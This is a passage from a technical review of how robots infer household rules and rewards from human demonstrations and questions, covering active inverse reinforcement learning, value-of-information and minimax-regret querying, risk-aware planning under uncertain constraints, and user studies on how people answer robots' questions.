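An optimization program produced the demonstrations by minimizing the squared distance between successive positions, the same cost the learner assumed. The tests therefore show that targeted requests beat random ones when the demonstrator behaves as the learner expects, but not whether a person would go as close to the boundary. If someone leaves 20 cm between themselves and the table, the GP will put the table's edge 20 cm too far out, however well GP-ACL chose the start and goal. The researchers also didn't compare GP-ACL with starts and goals chosen by an experienced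 designer, who might do much better than chance.

### Choosing a start by expected information

GP-ACL looks for uncertain parts of a boundary and doesn't calculate how much a demonstration is likely to reveal. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do calculate this, but for unknown rewards instead of constraints. Their learner chooses where the next demonstration should start as follows:

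1. Draw 20 possible rewards from the current posterior.
2. For each reward and each possible starting state, simulate two demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational expert with that reward.
3. Compare the probability of each simulated demonstration under the reward that produced it with its average probability under all 20 rewards.
4. Average the logarithms of these ratios for each starting state. This estimates the expected information gain, and the learner requests a demonstration from the state with the highest value.

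On a 36-cell grid, the calculation takes 1,440 simulated demonstrations per request. A second version simulates a few demonstrations from every start, then runs the rest from the starts that look most promising or are still very uncertain. On grids with a random reward in each cell, the first version needed about twice as many simulations to do as well.

The experiments used simulated experts on two kinds of small grid. In one, the learner knew where the goal was but not how bad it was to cross mud, water or lava, and one corner was a "jail" that nobody could leave. No action makes any difference in the jail, so the expert picks at random there. Under an earlier rule, the learner requests demonstrations from wherever the expert's actions are hardest to predict, so it chose the jail every time and learned nothing useful. Choosing by expected information gain avoided the jail. On both kinds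 of grid, it left less uncertainty than the other methods and led to plans that earned more reward.

The learner gained more information per request from whole demonstrations than from single actions. But it gained more from separate actions, each requested in a well-chosen state, than from one whole demonstration containing the same number of actions. The better choice depends on how much effort each takes. Bajgar and colleagues point out that a driver may find it more natural to drive for a while in a simulator than to label unrelated moments.

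A follow-up, *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows why the learner should also consider where the robot will go. The paper's PAC-EIG rule selects states where the current plan might be wrong. On a 10 by 10 grid where every task began in one of two cells, a version that gave more weight to states the robot was likely to visit found an optimal plan within 50 single-action queries. Without that weighting, PAC-EIG did about as well as a rule designed to learn the whole reward. On another grid, where tasks could begin anywhere, learning the whole reward worked about as well as looking for mistakes in the plan.

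The follow-up's bound on the number of demonstrations is too loose to help a designer set a budget. For a 25-cell floor with four moves, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 16 billion demonstrations if the designer wants a 90% chance that the plan loses less than 1 unit of reward.

### From rewards to constraints

The same calculation should work for constraints if the learner draws possible rule sets instead of rewards. Papadimitriou and colleagues' sampler already produces these. For the corner, the calculation gives the 0.22 bits above if it uses one rule set that forbids the corner and one that doesn't, weighted by their probabilities. But two things would change.

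The learner would usually want to choose the goal as well as the start, but the experiments by Bajgar and colleagues varied only the start. With the goal fixed, one plan for each sampled rule set covers every start, so 20 samples need 20 plans, which the inference has usually computed already. If the learner can also choose among 36 goals, it needs a plan for each goal under each rule set, or 720 plans for one request.

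A recent method makes the calculation practical for larger problems, but the learner still has to plan again for each new goal. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) learn a distribution over Q-values, the total rewards that an expert can expect after each action. Calculating a reward from Q-values takes one step, whereas calculating Q-values from a reward means solving a planning problem. An earlier fast method kept only a single estimate of the Q-values, which made its uncertainty too small and the method unsuitable for choosing requests. The new method models how uncertain the Q-values are and how they depend on each other. Bajgar and colleagues used it to choose starting states, and tested it on tasks that included a simulated motorway and two Atari games. All the possible starts share the same Q-values as long as the task stays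 the same, but a new goal changes them.

The second change is to check separately that the requested start and goal are safe, as GP-ACL does. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* illustrates a grid where the most informative starting cell is on penalized terrain. A learner that treats lava as penalized but allowed has no reason to avoid requesting a demonstration from such a cell. If lava is forbidden, the learner needs the check because the demonstrator would break the rule by starting there.

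### Requests that go wrong

GP-ACL only weakly checks that the start and goal it requests are permitted. By default, the first placement rule requires the GP to assign each a probability of at least 0.55 of being permitted. The second rule requires 0.55 for the goal and only 0.3 for the start. (The formula as printed calculates the probability that a point is forbidden, which looks like a sign error.) If the start and goal each had a 0.55 chance of being permitted, independently, both would be permitted in only about 30% of requests. But a stricter threshold would move them further from the doubtful boundary, making the path less likely to touch it.

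A request to start a demonstration somewhere forbidden matters little in simulation, but a person will either refuse or comply. A refusal would be useful evidence about whether that start is allowed, but GP-ACL has no step for using it.

Some requests are also impossible to carry out. A start for the arm is a list of seven joint angles. A person would have to guide the arm there by hand or steer it with a controller. Their path might reflect what is easy to steer as well as what is permitted.

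A demonstration can be unsafe even if it starts somewhere safe, because the learner picks the task to make the doubtful region attractive. If the far corner has a rotten floorboard that the person doesn't know about, they will probably walk onto it, since the corner is now on the best route. If the board holds, the learner will also conclude that the corner is permitted. Requests like this should go to someone who knows the house, or to a simulator if the region could be dangerous.

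A wrong reward can mislead the learner more here than in ordinary deliveries. Suppose the corner is permitted but dusty, and the person dislikes the dust as much as five extra steps, but the learner's reward leaves this out. On the errand with the box, the person would go through the corner only 28% of the time, rather than the 80% the learner predicts. Three avoidances should raise the probability of a rule from 0.11 to 0.25, but the learner raises it to 0.94. The same errand that makes an avoidance informative under the right reward therefore makes this learner confidently wrong after three demonstrations.

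The learner can rely on an avoidance only as far as p0 is accurate, but a crossing rules out a hard ban whatever the person likes or dislikes, as long as they know the rules and don't break them by accident. After a few avoidances, the learner can therefore test for a dislike as it could with the rug, by asking for a similar errand with a bigger shortcut. If going through the corner saved 15 steps, someone who disliked the dust as much as walking five extra steps would cross 99% of the time.

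## When is a question worth its cost, and what should the learner do without an answer?

Every request takes up someone's time, whether they answer a question or carry a box past a doubtful corner. *Value of information* expresses the benefit of a request in the same units as its cost. It is how much better the learner expects to act with the answer than without it:

value of question q = Σ P(a given q) × V(a) − V(now)

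V(now) is the expected value of the best plan at present, V(a) is the expected value of the best plan after answer a, and the sum runs over the possible answers. The question is worth asking if its value is greater than its cost.

### Pricing a question about the corner

Suppose going through the far corner saves 2 minutes on the next errand, and entering a forbidden place is as bad as losing 30 minutes. After the ten deliveries, the probability that the corner is forbidden is 0.11. Going through it would therefore lose 0.11 × 30 − 2 = 1.3 minutes on average, so without an answer the robot takes the detour.

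With a perfect answer, the robot could use the shortcut in the 89% of cases where it is permitted, which is worth 0.89 × 2 = 1.78 minutes. If the owner answers correctly 90% of the time, they will say "permitted" with probability 0.812. That answer lowers the probability of a ban to 0.014, and the shortcut then gains 1.59 minutes on average. After "forbidden", the robot takes the detour, as it would have done without asking. The question is therefore worth 0.812 × 1.59 = 1.29 minutes. It would be worth nothing if the owner were right less than 63% of the time, because the robot would take the detour whatever they said.

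By this measure, asking about the locked room is worth nothing, because no plan uses the room. Asking about the rug is also worth nothing for trips from the kitchen to the study, because the other route is just as good. The value also depends on how often the robot will use the answer. If it will run the corner errand 100 times and has no other way to learn the rule, the question is worth 129 minutes.

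*MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) applies the same comparison to a robot that must work out which object a person is pointing at. In one test, the two leading candidates were bottles with probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41. The robot discards unlikely candidates and rescales the rest, here to 0.57 and 0.43. A question that distinguishes the bottles is worth asking if it costs less than 43% of the reward for success. Allowing questions raised the share of successful plans from 83.3% to 91.7%, but this is only two more successes in 24 trials (eight tasks, repeated three times each). The robot can ask only one yes/no question, and it assumes the answer is right.

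### Which side effects matter?

An owner may be unable to say how many minutes a violation is worth. The method in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) works without this number because the robot changes only what it already knows it may change, such as its own position, and what it gets explicit permission to change. It asks questions only to find a better plan than the one it has.

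In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest path dirties a carpet. Other paths open a door, and some of those also move one of two boxes. The room has a third box and another door too, but no best plan would ever touch them, whatever the owner allowed. The paper calls such features irrelevant and proves that its algorithm finds all the relevant ones:

1. Plan as if the owner allowed every doubtful change. The path crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
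2. Forbid dirtying the carpet and plan again. The new path moves a box and opens a door, so both are relevant.
3. Keep forbidding combinations of the relevant features found so far, until no new ones appear.

The four relevant features in this example give 16 combinations, but the algorithm can skip 11 because an earlier plan already covers them.

If the robot may interrupt the owner only once, and ask about a limited number of features, it also has to choose among the relevant ones. The paper's rule is to minimize *maximum regret*, the most the robot could lose by not having asked something else. Suppose the robot can ask about only one of two shortcuts, a garden path that saves 5 minutes or a waxed floor that saves 3. If it asks about the garden and only the floor is permitted, it loses 3 minutes. If it asks about the floor and only the garden is permitted, it loses 5, so it asks about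 the garden.

This rule needs no probabilities, which is useful when nobody trusts the prior, but it ignores useful information when the prior is good. If the garden has a 10% chance of being permitted and the floor has a 90% chance, a perfect answer about the garden is worth 0.5 minutes and one about the floor is worth 2.7 minutes, so the robot should ask about the floor.

The researchers ran 1,500 trials on a 6 by 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Their algorithm matched an exhaustive search over possible questions and took less time. A greedy method, which builds up the question one plan at a time, did well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets but fell behind as the number grew. The algorithm's advantage over it was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, even random choices worked well.

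The greedy method also chose poorly when the robot had the option of opening a door and closing it afterwards. It asked whether it could open the door and whether it had to close it. The paper's algorithm asked about the door and the carpet, because closing the door takes only one extra step.

In large problems, the robot may need shortcuts to search for a question. These can lead it to ask something less useful, but it still acts only on permissions it has received. The shortcuts therefore can't make its final plan unsafe, provided that the answers are correct and the list of features includes everything the owner cares about.

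### Finding a safe plan or proving there is none

The 2018 method assumes that the robot already has a safe plan. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, consider a robot that has none. It has to find one, or show that none exists, with as few questions as possible on average.

Suppose two routes to a guest room go through the same closed door, after which one crosses a rug and the other crosses waxed floor. The probability that the robot is allowed to open the door is 0.5, and the probability that it is allowed to cross is 0.6 each for the rug and the floor. With these probabilities, which come from an example in the paper, asking about the door first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a "no" rules out both routes. A natural alternative is to pick the route most likely to be allowed and ask about the part of it most likely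 to be allowed, which is the rug or the floor. That takes 2.24 questions on average.

The paper's method tracks progress towards two possible outcomes, proving that no safe plan exists and finding one. The robot can prove that no safe plan exists once it knows that each route contains something forbidden. It has found a safe plan once it has permission for the door and at least one of the two floors. The simpler of the paper's two scoring rules adds up a feature's expected contribution to each outcome. The door scores 0.75 and each floor scores 0.5, so the robot asks about the door.

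That rule can go wrong when a safe plan is unlikely. If the door is permitted with probability 0.9 but each floor with only 0.1, the rule still starts with the door and needs an average of 2.71 questions. The second scoring rule also estimates how likely a safe plan is, so it starts with one of the floors and needs an average of 2.09.

On 6 by 6 grids with 10 to 14 carpets, both rules needed nearly as few questions as the optimal strategy. With 14 carpets, calculating the optimal strategy took about 41 seconds per question, far longer than either rule took. The second rule came slightly closer to optimal but needed a little more computation.

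The researchers treat permissions as independent, so the robot learns nothing about the other carpets from a "no" about one. In a household with a general rule against walking on carpets, that assumption would be false, and the robot would ask more questions than it needs to.

### Planning a series of questions

*Knowing When to Ask* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the burden of each interruption. The drone starts with a probability that each doubtful obstacle is passable. A search then lists possible paths from shortest to longest, along with the obstacles that must be passable for each path to work. The program ignores obstacles that affect no candidate path. It then works out the least burdensome series of questions that will identify the best available path, choosing each question based on the previous answer.

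In the simulations, each interruption costs 10 and each obstacle mentioned costs 1, so asking about two obstacles together costs 12. Asking about one costs 11, plus another 11 if the answer doesn't settle the route. Asking separately has a lower expected cost only if the first answer has more than a 91% chance of settling the route.

The researchers simulated 20 simple scenarios and 5 complex ones, with five runs of each. A drone that never asked questions succeeded in 71% of the simple runs and 40% of the complex ones. Asking about every uncertainty raised both figures to 100%, and planned questions did the same with 56.8% fewer queries. A real drone succeeded on every task with either method, averaging 1.3 questions per task when it planned them and 2.7 when it asked about everything. Without questions, it succeeded on only one of three commands, mainly because it flew to the wrong box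 when the command didn't specify which one. That result supports clarifying instructions more than it supports asking about obstacles.

The method minimizes the cost of its questions but keeps asking until only one path remains, without weighing that cost against the time an answer would save. It would ask about the corner even if the shortcut saved two seconds rather than two minutes. Its probabilities come from a perception system. A posterior from demonstrations could replace them, though the calculation treats the obstacles as independent.

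A robot can also decide when to ask by using an error rate instead of a penalty for each question. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) uses labelled examples to calibrate a set of candidate actions. If the user accepts a 10% error rate, the set should contain a correct option at least 90% of the time. The robot acts if the set contains one action and asks a question if it contains several. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to step in, then learns from what they do. The 90% guarantee requires new situations to come from the same distribution as the labelled examples.

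### Asking where the plan could do worst

An average can hide a small chance of a very bad result. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Brown, Cui and Niekum, focuses on bad results when choosing questions about rewards. The learner samples possible rewards from its posterior. For each starting state, it calculates how much worse its current plan would do under each sampled reward than the best plan for that reward. It asks about the state where the 95th percentile of this loss is highest, and stops asking when that percentile is low enough for every state, for example below 5% of the best achievable reward.

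On a grid with sparse rewards, a learner asking random questions needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. When the learner asked for critiques of whole paths, the risk-based method took about 0.01 seconds per round, compared with 866 seconds for ARC, Cui and Niekum's earlier information-gain method, though ARC learned more from each critique.

The same calculation would work for constraints if the learner sampled rule sets. If the probability of a ban is 0.11, a plan through the corner has a 95th-percentile loss of 28 minutes, which is the 30-minute penalty minus the 2 minutes saved. If the probability were 0.04, the 95th-percentile loss would be zero, because this measure does not reflect any ban with a probability below 5%, however serious the violation would be.

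### Acting while in doubt

Sometimes nobody is available to answer. Suppose the owner is out and the robot can choose among three routes. One is the hallway, which the robot knows is permitted because people use it every day.

| Route | Minutes | Probability that it is forbidden | Average cost, counting a violation as 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 9 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Past the piano | 8 | 0.03 | 8.9 |
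| Far corner | 7 | 0.11 | 10.3 |

**Avoiding places above a threshold.** If the robot avoids only places whose probability of being forbidden is above 0.5, it takes the far corner, which has the highest average cost. A better threshold is the time saved over the hallway route divided by the cost of a violation. This threshold is 0.067 for the corner and 0.033 for the piano. Only the piano falls below its threshold, so the robot goes past the piano. A single fixed threshold can't suit every errand, and it doesn't limit the risk of a whole path, which grows with each doubtful place the path crosses.

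*Chance-constrained planning*, which Chou and colleagues' planner used, picks the quickest path whose total chance of a violation is below a limit. Lowering the limit from 5% to 1% makes the robot switch from the path past the piano to the hallway, which takes a minute longer. A learner with samples from a posterior can estimate a path's risk as the share of sampled rule sets that the path breaks. With 1,000 independent samples, an estimate near 1% is usually accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points.

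The limit means something different when the robot repeats an errand. If the robot has a 3% chance of accidentally slipping onto forbidden floor each time it passes the piano, 100 trips will almost certainly include at least one violation. If the 3% is instead the probability that a fixed rule forbids the route, there is a 97% chance of no violations and a 3% chance of 100, assuming nobody objects along the way. The expected number of violations is three in both cases, but a single answer could remove the risk only in the second.

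**Planning for the worst plausible rules.** A *robust* planner judges each path by the plausible set of rules under which that path does worst. If every ban with a probability above 1% counts as plausible, the robot takes the hallway. The hallway adds only a minute here, but the same kind of caution made the drone's path far worse in Chou and colleagues' maze, and sometimes it rules out every route.

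A robust planner can instead minimize regret, as the 2018 method does when choosing questions. Suppose going through the corner saves 20 minutes if the corner is permitted, but leaves the robot 10 minutes worse off than the detour would if it is forbidden. A planner that considers only the worst outcome takes the detour, but one that minimizes regret goes through the corner, because it could lose at most 10 minutes that way, compared with 20 by taking the detour. It would do so even if the probability of a ban were 0.9, when going through the corner leaves the robot 7 minutes worse off on average.

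### Treating unfamiliar places as suspect

A learner can also become more cautious as it moves away from what the demonstrators did, without inferring any rules. SafeQIL, a Q-learning method by Papadopoulos and Vouros, partly works this way. A neural network estimates the probability φ that a state comes from the demonstrations. The learner receives mostly the ordinary reward in familiar states and mostly a penalty of log φ in unfamiliar ones. The penalty is −0.7 when φ is 0.5 and −4.6 when φ is 0.01.

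Training also discourages the learner from assigning a higher value to an action in an unfamiliar state than to the demonstrated action in the most similar familiar state. Otherwise, a high reward could lead it into unfamiliar states. The learner can still pass through these states, and the smaller penalties in familiar states encourage it to return.

People used a keyboard to give 40 demonstrations of each of four simulated tasks. The table gives the average reward per run, then the average cost of violations. VICRL infers a distribution over constraints, while the unconstrained learner only maximizes reward.

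| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | Unconstrained | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal past obstacles | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL's violation cost was 30% lower than the unconstrained learner's on the first task and at least 76% lower on the others. But it also earned much less reward, and its average reward was negative on the last two tasks. The people broke no constraints and earned more than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, so safety did not require such low reward. VICRL had fewer violations than SafeQIL on the circling and button tasks, but on the first task it had more than even the unconstrained learner. The averages come from only three training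 runs per method, and SafeQIL's violation cost on the button task varied widely between runs.

When the researchers removed the limit on the value of unfamiliar actions, the violation cost on the first task fell from 34 to 29 on average but varied much more between runs. The limit therefore seems to have made the results more consistent without reducing violations on average.

SafeQIL's caution depends on how unfamiliar a state is, regardless of whether the demonstrators had any reason to go there. In the house, it would be cautious about both the rug and the far corner, although the ten deliveries are strong evidence of a rule only for the rug.

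## What changes when the answers come from real people?

Most of the experiments described so far, including the tests of GP-ACL, ACOL and ARC, used simulated people. The experiments in which real people demonstrated constraints had few participants and simple rules. Scobee and Sastry recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. *X-MEN* (2022), which presents another constraint-inference method, used 10 volunteers, who knew what to avoid and tended to take the shortest permitted path. That is close to what a nominal model predicts, so inferring constraints is probably easier in such tests than in a real household. Studies of reward inference have used similar numbers of people. For example, *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had 11 people test ways for a robot to judge when it has seen enough demonstrations.

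The best evidence on how people respond to a robot's questions comes from studies of skills and preferences, so applying it to house rules is an extrapolation.

### Which questions are easy to answer?

Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, first looked at what people ask when they are the learners. Twelve people watched two recorded demonstrations of each of four tasks, such as building a "sandwich" from coloured circles, and could ask anything they liked. They asked about 41 questions each. Of these, 82% were about a feature of the task, such as whether the top circle had to be green, 14% were requests to judge an action, and 4% were requests for a demonstration. Many of the feature questions were about constraints, with 35% about whether something had to have a certain value and 27% about whether it was allowed to.

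In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, add salt and pour a soft drink. The robot asked two scripted questions about each skill, and the participants then ranked the kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Ranked smartest by | Ranked easiest by | Seconds to ask | Seconds to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label ("Can I pour cereal like this?") | 3 | 10 | 14.1 | 3.3 |
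| Demonstration ("Can you show me from here?") | 2 | 3 | 7.4 | 24.1 |
| Feature ("Can I pour at different heights?") | 13 | 5 | 9.6 | 7.2 |

Only the difference in smartness was statistically significant. Each kind of question was also paired with a single skill, so some of the differences may come from the skills rather than the questions. Feature questions took longer to answer than label questions mainly because a few people didn't understand them. Without those cases, the average was 4.1 seconds.

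For the far corner, a request for a demonstration and a direct question were worth almost the same, at 0.22 and 0.23 bits. In this experiment, a demonstration took about 31 seconds including the request, and a feature question took about 17. At those speeds, the direct question gives nearly twice as much information per second. Its advantage would probably be larger for carrying a box across a house, which takes longer to demonstrate than adding salt.

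One label question in the experiment showed a way of pouring cereal that broke no rule but appeared in none of the participants' 36 demonstrations, probably because it was hard to push the robot's arm into that position. If a learner expected one demonstration in five to pour this way, the absence would multiply the odds that it was banned by about 3,000. Answering the label question would take a participant three seconds and correct the error.

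Cakmak and Thomaz note that teachers sometimes ignore questions they consider bad, so a learner shouldn't treat silence as a yes or a no. Earlier, in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) tried three arrangements: the robot asked on every turn, only under certain conditions, or only when the person invited a question. *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* cites this work as evidence that constant questions make the interaction poor.

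The cooking robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by giving interruptions a penalty that is high just after a question and falls with time. It asks only when its uncertainty about the person's goal exceeds that penalty. When choosing a question, it treats all possible answers as equally likely, which would work poorly for questions about rules. For the far corner, where "permitted" is much more likely, this assumption would put the information gain from a 90% reliable answer at about −0.05 bits instead of 0.23.

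### Choosing comparisons that people can judge

Suppose a robot is learning how fast a car should merge, and every speed from 20 to 30 mph is equally likely to be right. Asking someone to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 mph would split the possibilities in half, but few people could tell the two apart. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, use this example to criticize volume removal, an earlier method that selects questions whose possible answers are equally likely. They prove that asking a person to choose between two identical paths is optimal under that method.

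The robot instead chooses questions by information gain, which accounts for the person's uncertainty. A question comparing two identical paths scores 0 bits, while one that the person can answer with certainty but the robot can't predict scores 1 bit. A Boltzmann model describes the person's uncertainty. Under this model, someone picks the better of two paths 52% of the time if their rewards differ by 0.1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3.

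Fifteen people tested both rules on two simulated tasks, and 12 people did so with a real robot arm. On each task they answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen each one. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. On the simulated tasks, they also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from the information-gain questions.

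An "about equal" option is another way to avoid forced guesses. In Bıyık and colleagues' model, someone comparing two equally good paths chooses "about equal" 46% of the time and each path 27% of the time. The option reduced wrong answers in simulation, but the studies with people didn't include it.

In another study, 15 people trained the arm both with five demonstrations alone and with one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons chosen by the older rule. They preferred the method with comparisons and thought the robot did the task better after it, but they didn't find that method significantly easier. Many struggled to steer the arm. After learning from demonstrations alone, the robot sometimes put so much weight on avoiding an obstacle that it wouldn't reach for a nearby goal. A constraint learner could make the same mistake by inferring a forbidden zone that is too large.

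### How requests change later demonstrations

*Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou and Eiben, 2025) studied how a robot's requests affect its teachers. Twenty-six people used a joystick to show a simulated arm how to push a cube past an obstacle. They gave ten demonstrations from starting positions they chose themselves, ten from positions the robot requested, ten more from positions they chose, and ten on a harder task. For half the participants, the robot followed a *curriculum*, requesting positions near the goal first and then further away. For the others, it requested demonstrations where it was most uncertain.

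During the requests, the curriculum group had a median of 5 failed attempts, compared with 11 for the other group, and finished in about 40% of the other group's time. The measured time included the robot's training between requests, so shorter training may explain some of the difference. Reported workload didn't differ significantly between the groups.

When people chose their own starting positions again, their demonstrations led to a median success rate of 90% in the curriculum group and 0% in the other. But each group's demonstrations trained a different learning algorithm, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect on teaching. The participants' accounts suggest a smaller difference, since 7 of 13 in the curriculum group said they had adapted their strategy, compared with 5 of 13 in the other.

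Such changes affect a constraint learner because p0 depends on where a demonstration starts. If people learn from a robot's requests to start their deliveries beside the study, where p0 for the rug is only 0.02, a learner that still uses 0.5 will greatly overstate the evidence for a rule.

### What does a "no" refer to?

A "no" to "May I cross the rug?" may express only a dislike, and asking again hardly helps. Suppose the owner says no on three different days. A learner that treats each "no" as a 90% reliable report of a rule raises its probability that the rule exists from 0.45 to 0.998. But an owner who says no out of dislike would do so every day, apart from slips, and a learner that allows for this reaches only 0.63.

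People may also answer about the present case when the robot is asking about a general rule. One of Cakmak and Thomaz's participants said yes to a way of pouring cereal, then wrote in the questionnaire that it would work only with a full box. Some participants left out such details because they didn't trust the robot to understand them.

A "no" can be just as temporary. Suppose that on one day in five, the far corner is off limits for a passing reason, such as a wet floor. A "no" that is 90% reliable about whether the corner is off limits today should raise the probability of a standing rule from 0.11 to 0.30. A learner that treats the "no" as an answer about the standing rule would raise the probability to 0.53.

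A "yes" can mislead in the same way. Suppose the learner assigns probability 0.1 to a complete ban on crossing the rug and 0.3 to a ban only when carrying drinks. The owner says it may cross with a book. If the answer is reliable, the probability that it may not cross with drinks falls from 0.40 to 0.33, but a learner that marks the rug as permitted will set it to zero. People may also allow themselves things they wouldn't allow a robot. Bıyık and colleagues cite research suggesting that people want self-driving cars to drive more timidly than they do themselves.

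### When the demonstrator is teaching

People behave differently when they are trying to teach than when they are just doing the task. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper that dates from 2016, using coloured tiles, some of which were safe and some of which lost the player points. They told all participants which colours were safe. One group simply played, while the other knew that someone else would watch and try to learn which ones were safe. Sixty people took part, and the analysis covered 58.

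The teachers visited a greater variety of safe colours and went back over tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the players. Both groups earned about the same. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that people are just doing the task, recovered the rewards more accurately from the teachers. In another experiment, with 59 people, teachers more often took routes that made their goal clear early.

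Ho and colleagues model a teacher as someone who imagines an observer:

P(path given rule, teaching) ∝ P(observer infers rule from path)^α

The observer assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the task, and α controls how strongly the teacher favours the clearest paths. If α = 1 and the observer starts from even odds on a rule against crossing the rug, seeing the person cross would make the observer certain that there is no rule, while seeing them avoid the rug would leave a probability of 1/3 that there is no rule. When there is no rule, the teacher therefore crosses with probability 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75 instead of 0.5, so each avoidance multiplies the odds of a rule by 4 instead of 2. The table starts from the usual prior of 0.1.

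| Place | Chance of a visit if just doing the task | Chance of a visit if teaching | Probability of a rule after three avoidances, doing | The same, teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Far corner | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

The corner's 0.67 is probably too high, because the formula doesn't account for the effort of a ten-step detour. In the tile game, extra steps on safe tiles don't lose the player any points.

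A learner that mistakes teaching for ordinary work will be too unsure of real rules and ask some extra questions. The opposite mistake is worse, because a learner that took the ten ordinary deliveries for lessons would become almost certain that the corner was forbidden. If the learner instead gives teaching and ordinary work a probability of one half each, three avoidances of the corner raise the probability of a rule only to 0.18. It should therefore ask the person which they are doing before it starts recording.

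### Treating 70% as 99%

Suppose people's answers about the far corner are right 70% of the time, but the learner assumes 99%. Each answer of "forbidden" should multiply the odds of a rule by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, but the learner multiplies them by 99.

| Independent answers | Learner that assumes 99% | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| One "permitted" | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| One "forbidden" | 0.92 | 0.22 |
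| Two "forbidden" | 0.999 | 0.40 |
| Three "forbidden" | over 0.999 | 0.61 |

The learner would probably stop asking after one "forbidden" answer, although 78% of the corners it marked as forbidden on that basis would be permitted. At the true reliability, it needs six answers that all agree to reach 0.95.

The learner can estimate how often people answer correctly by mixing in questions with known answers. If people are right 70% of the time, twenty of these questions would measure that rate to within about ten percentage points. But the check questions may be easier than the doubtful cases, so the estimate could be too high.

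Asking the same question again helps only if the errors are independent. Someone who misunderstood "the corner" the first time will probably misunderstand it again, and if all the errors are like that, the probability stays at 0.22 however often they repeat their answer. Rephrasing the question or pointing at the place gives them a chance to notice the mistake.

Asking people why they avoided something can show whether they were following a rule, acting on a dislike, or avoiding a temporary hazard such as a wet floor. The robot will usually have to ask for the reason explicitly, since most of Cakmak and Thomaz's participants answered with a plain yes or no. Even then, someone may give a respectable reason for something they do out of habit.

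The robot can also tell people what the demonstrations leave unclear. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who always keeps a cup upright but moves it past a laptop at varying distances. The demonstrations don't show whether the person doesn't care how close the cup gets to the laptop or was too busy keeping it upright to control the distance. The robot therefore looks for features that vary a lot, says which ones it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after hearing this explanation than without guidance.

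That puts the work back on someone who has already struggled, so *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses comparisons instead. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards its estimates for the neglected ones, and tells the person which features to focus on. In a user study, the targeted questions and the explanations each improved learning, and they worked better together. However, the model assumes that people then ignore all other features. If the owner chooses a path that crosses the rug because the other path passes a vase, a robot that asked only about the rug will take the choice as approval of crossing the rug.

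Sometimes two people give conflicting answers and both are right, because they have different rules. Suppose one member of a household says the corner is forbidden and another says it is permitted, and each answer is 90% reliable. A learner that pools the answers returns to the probability it had before asking, 0.11, that the corner is forbidden. If it keeps a separate posterior for each person, the probability is 0.53 under the first person's rules and 0.01 under the second's, but each posterior then rests on a single answer. As a compromise, the learner can start with a probability of 0.8 that the two share their rules and otherwise treat the rules as independent, which gives 0.23 and 0.08. The household still has to decide whose rule the robot should follow.
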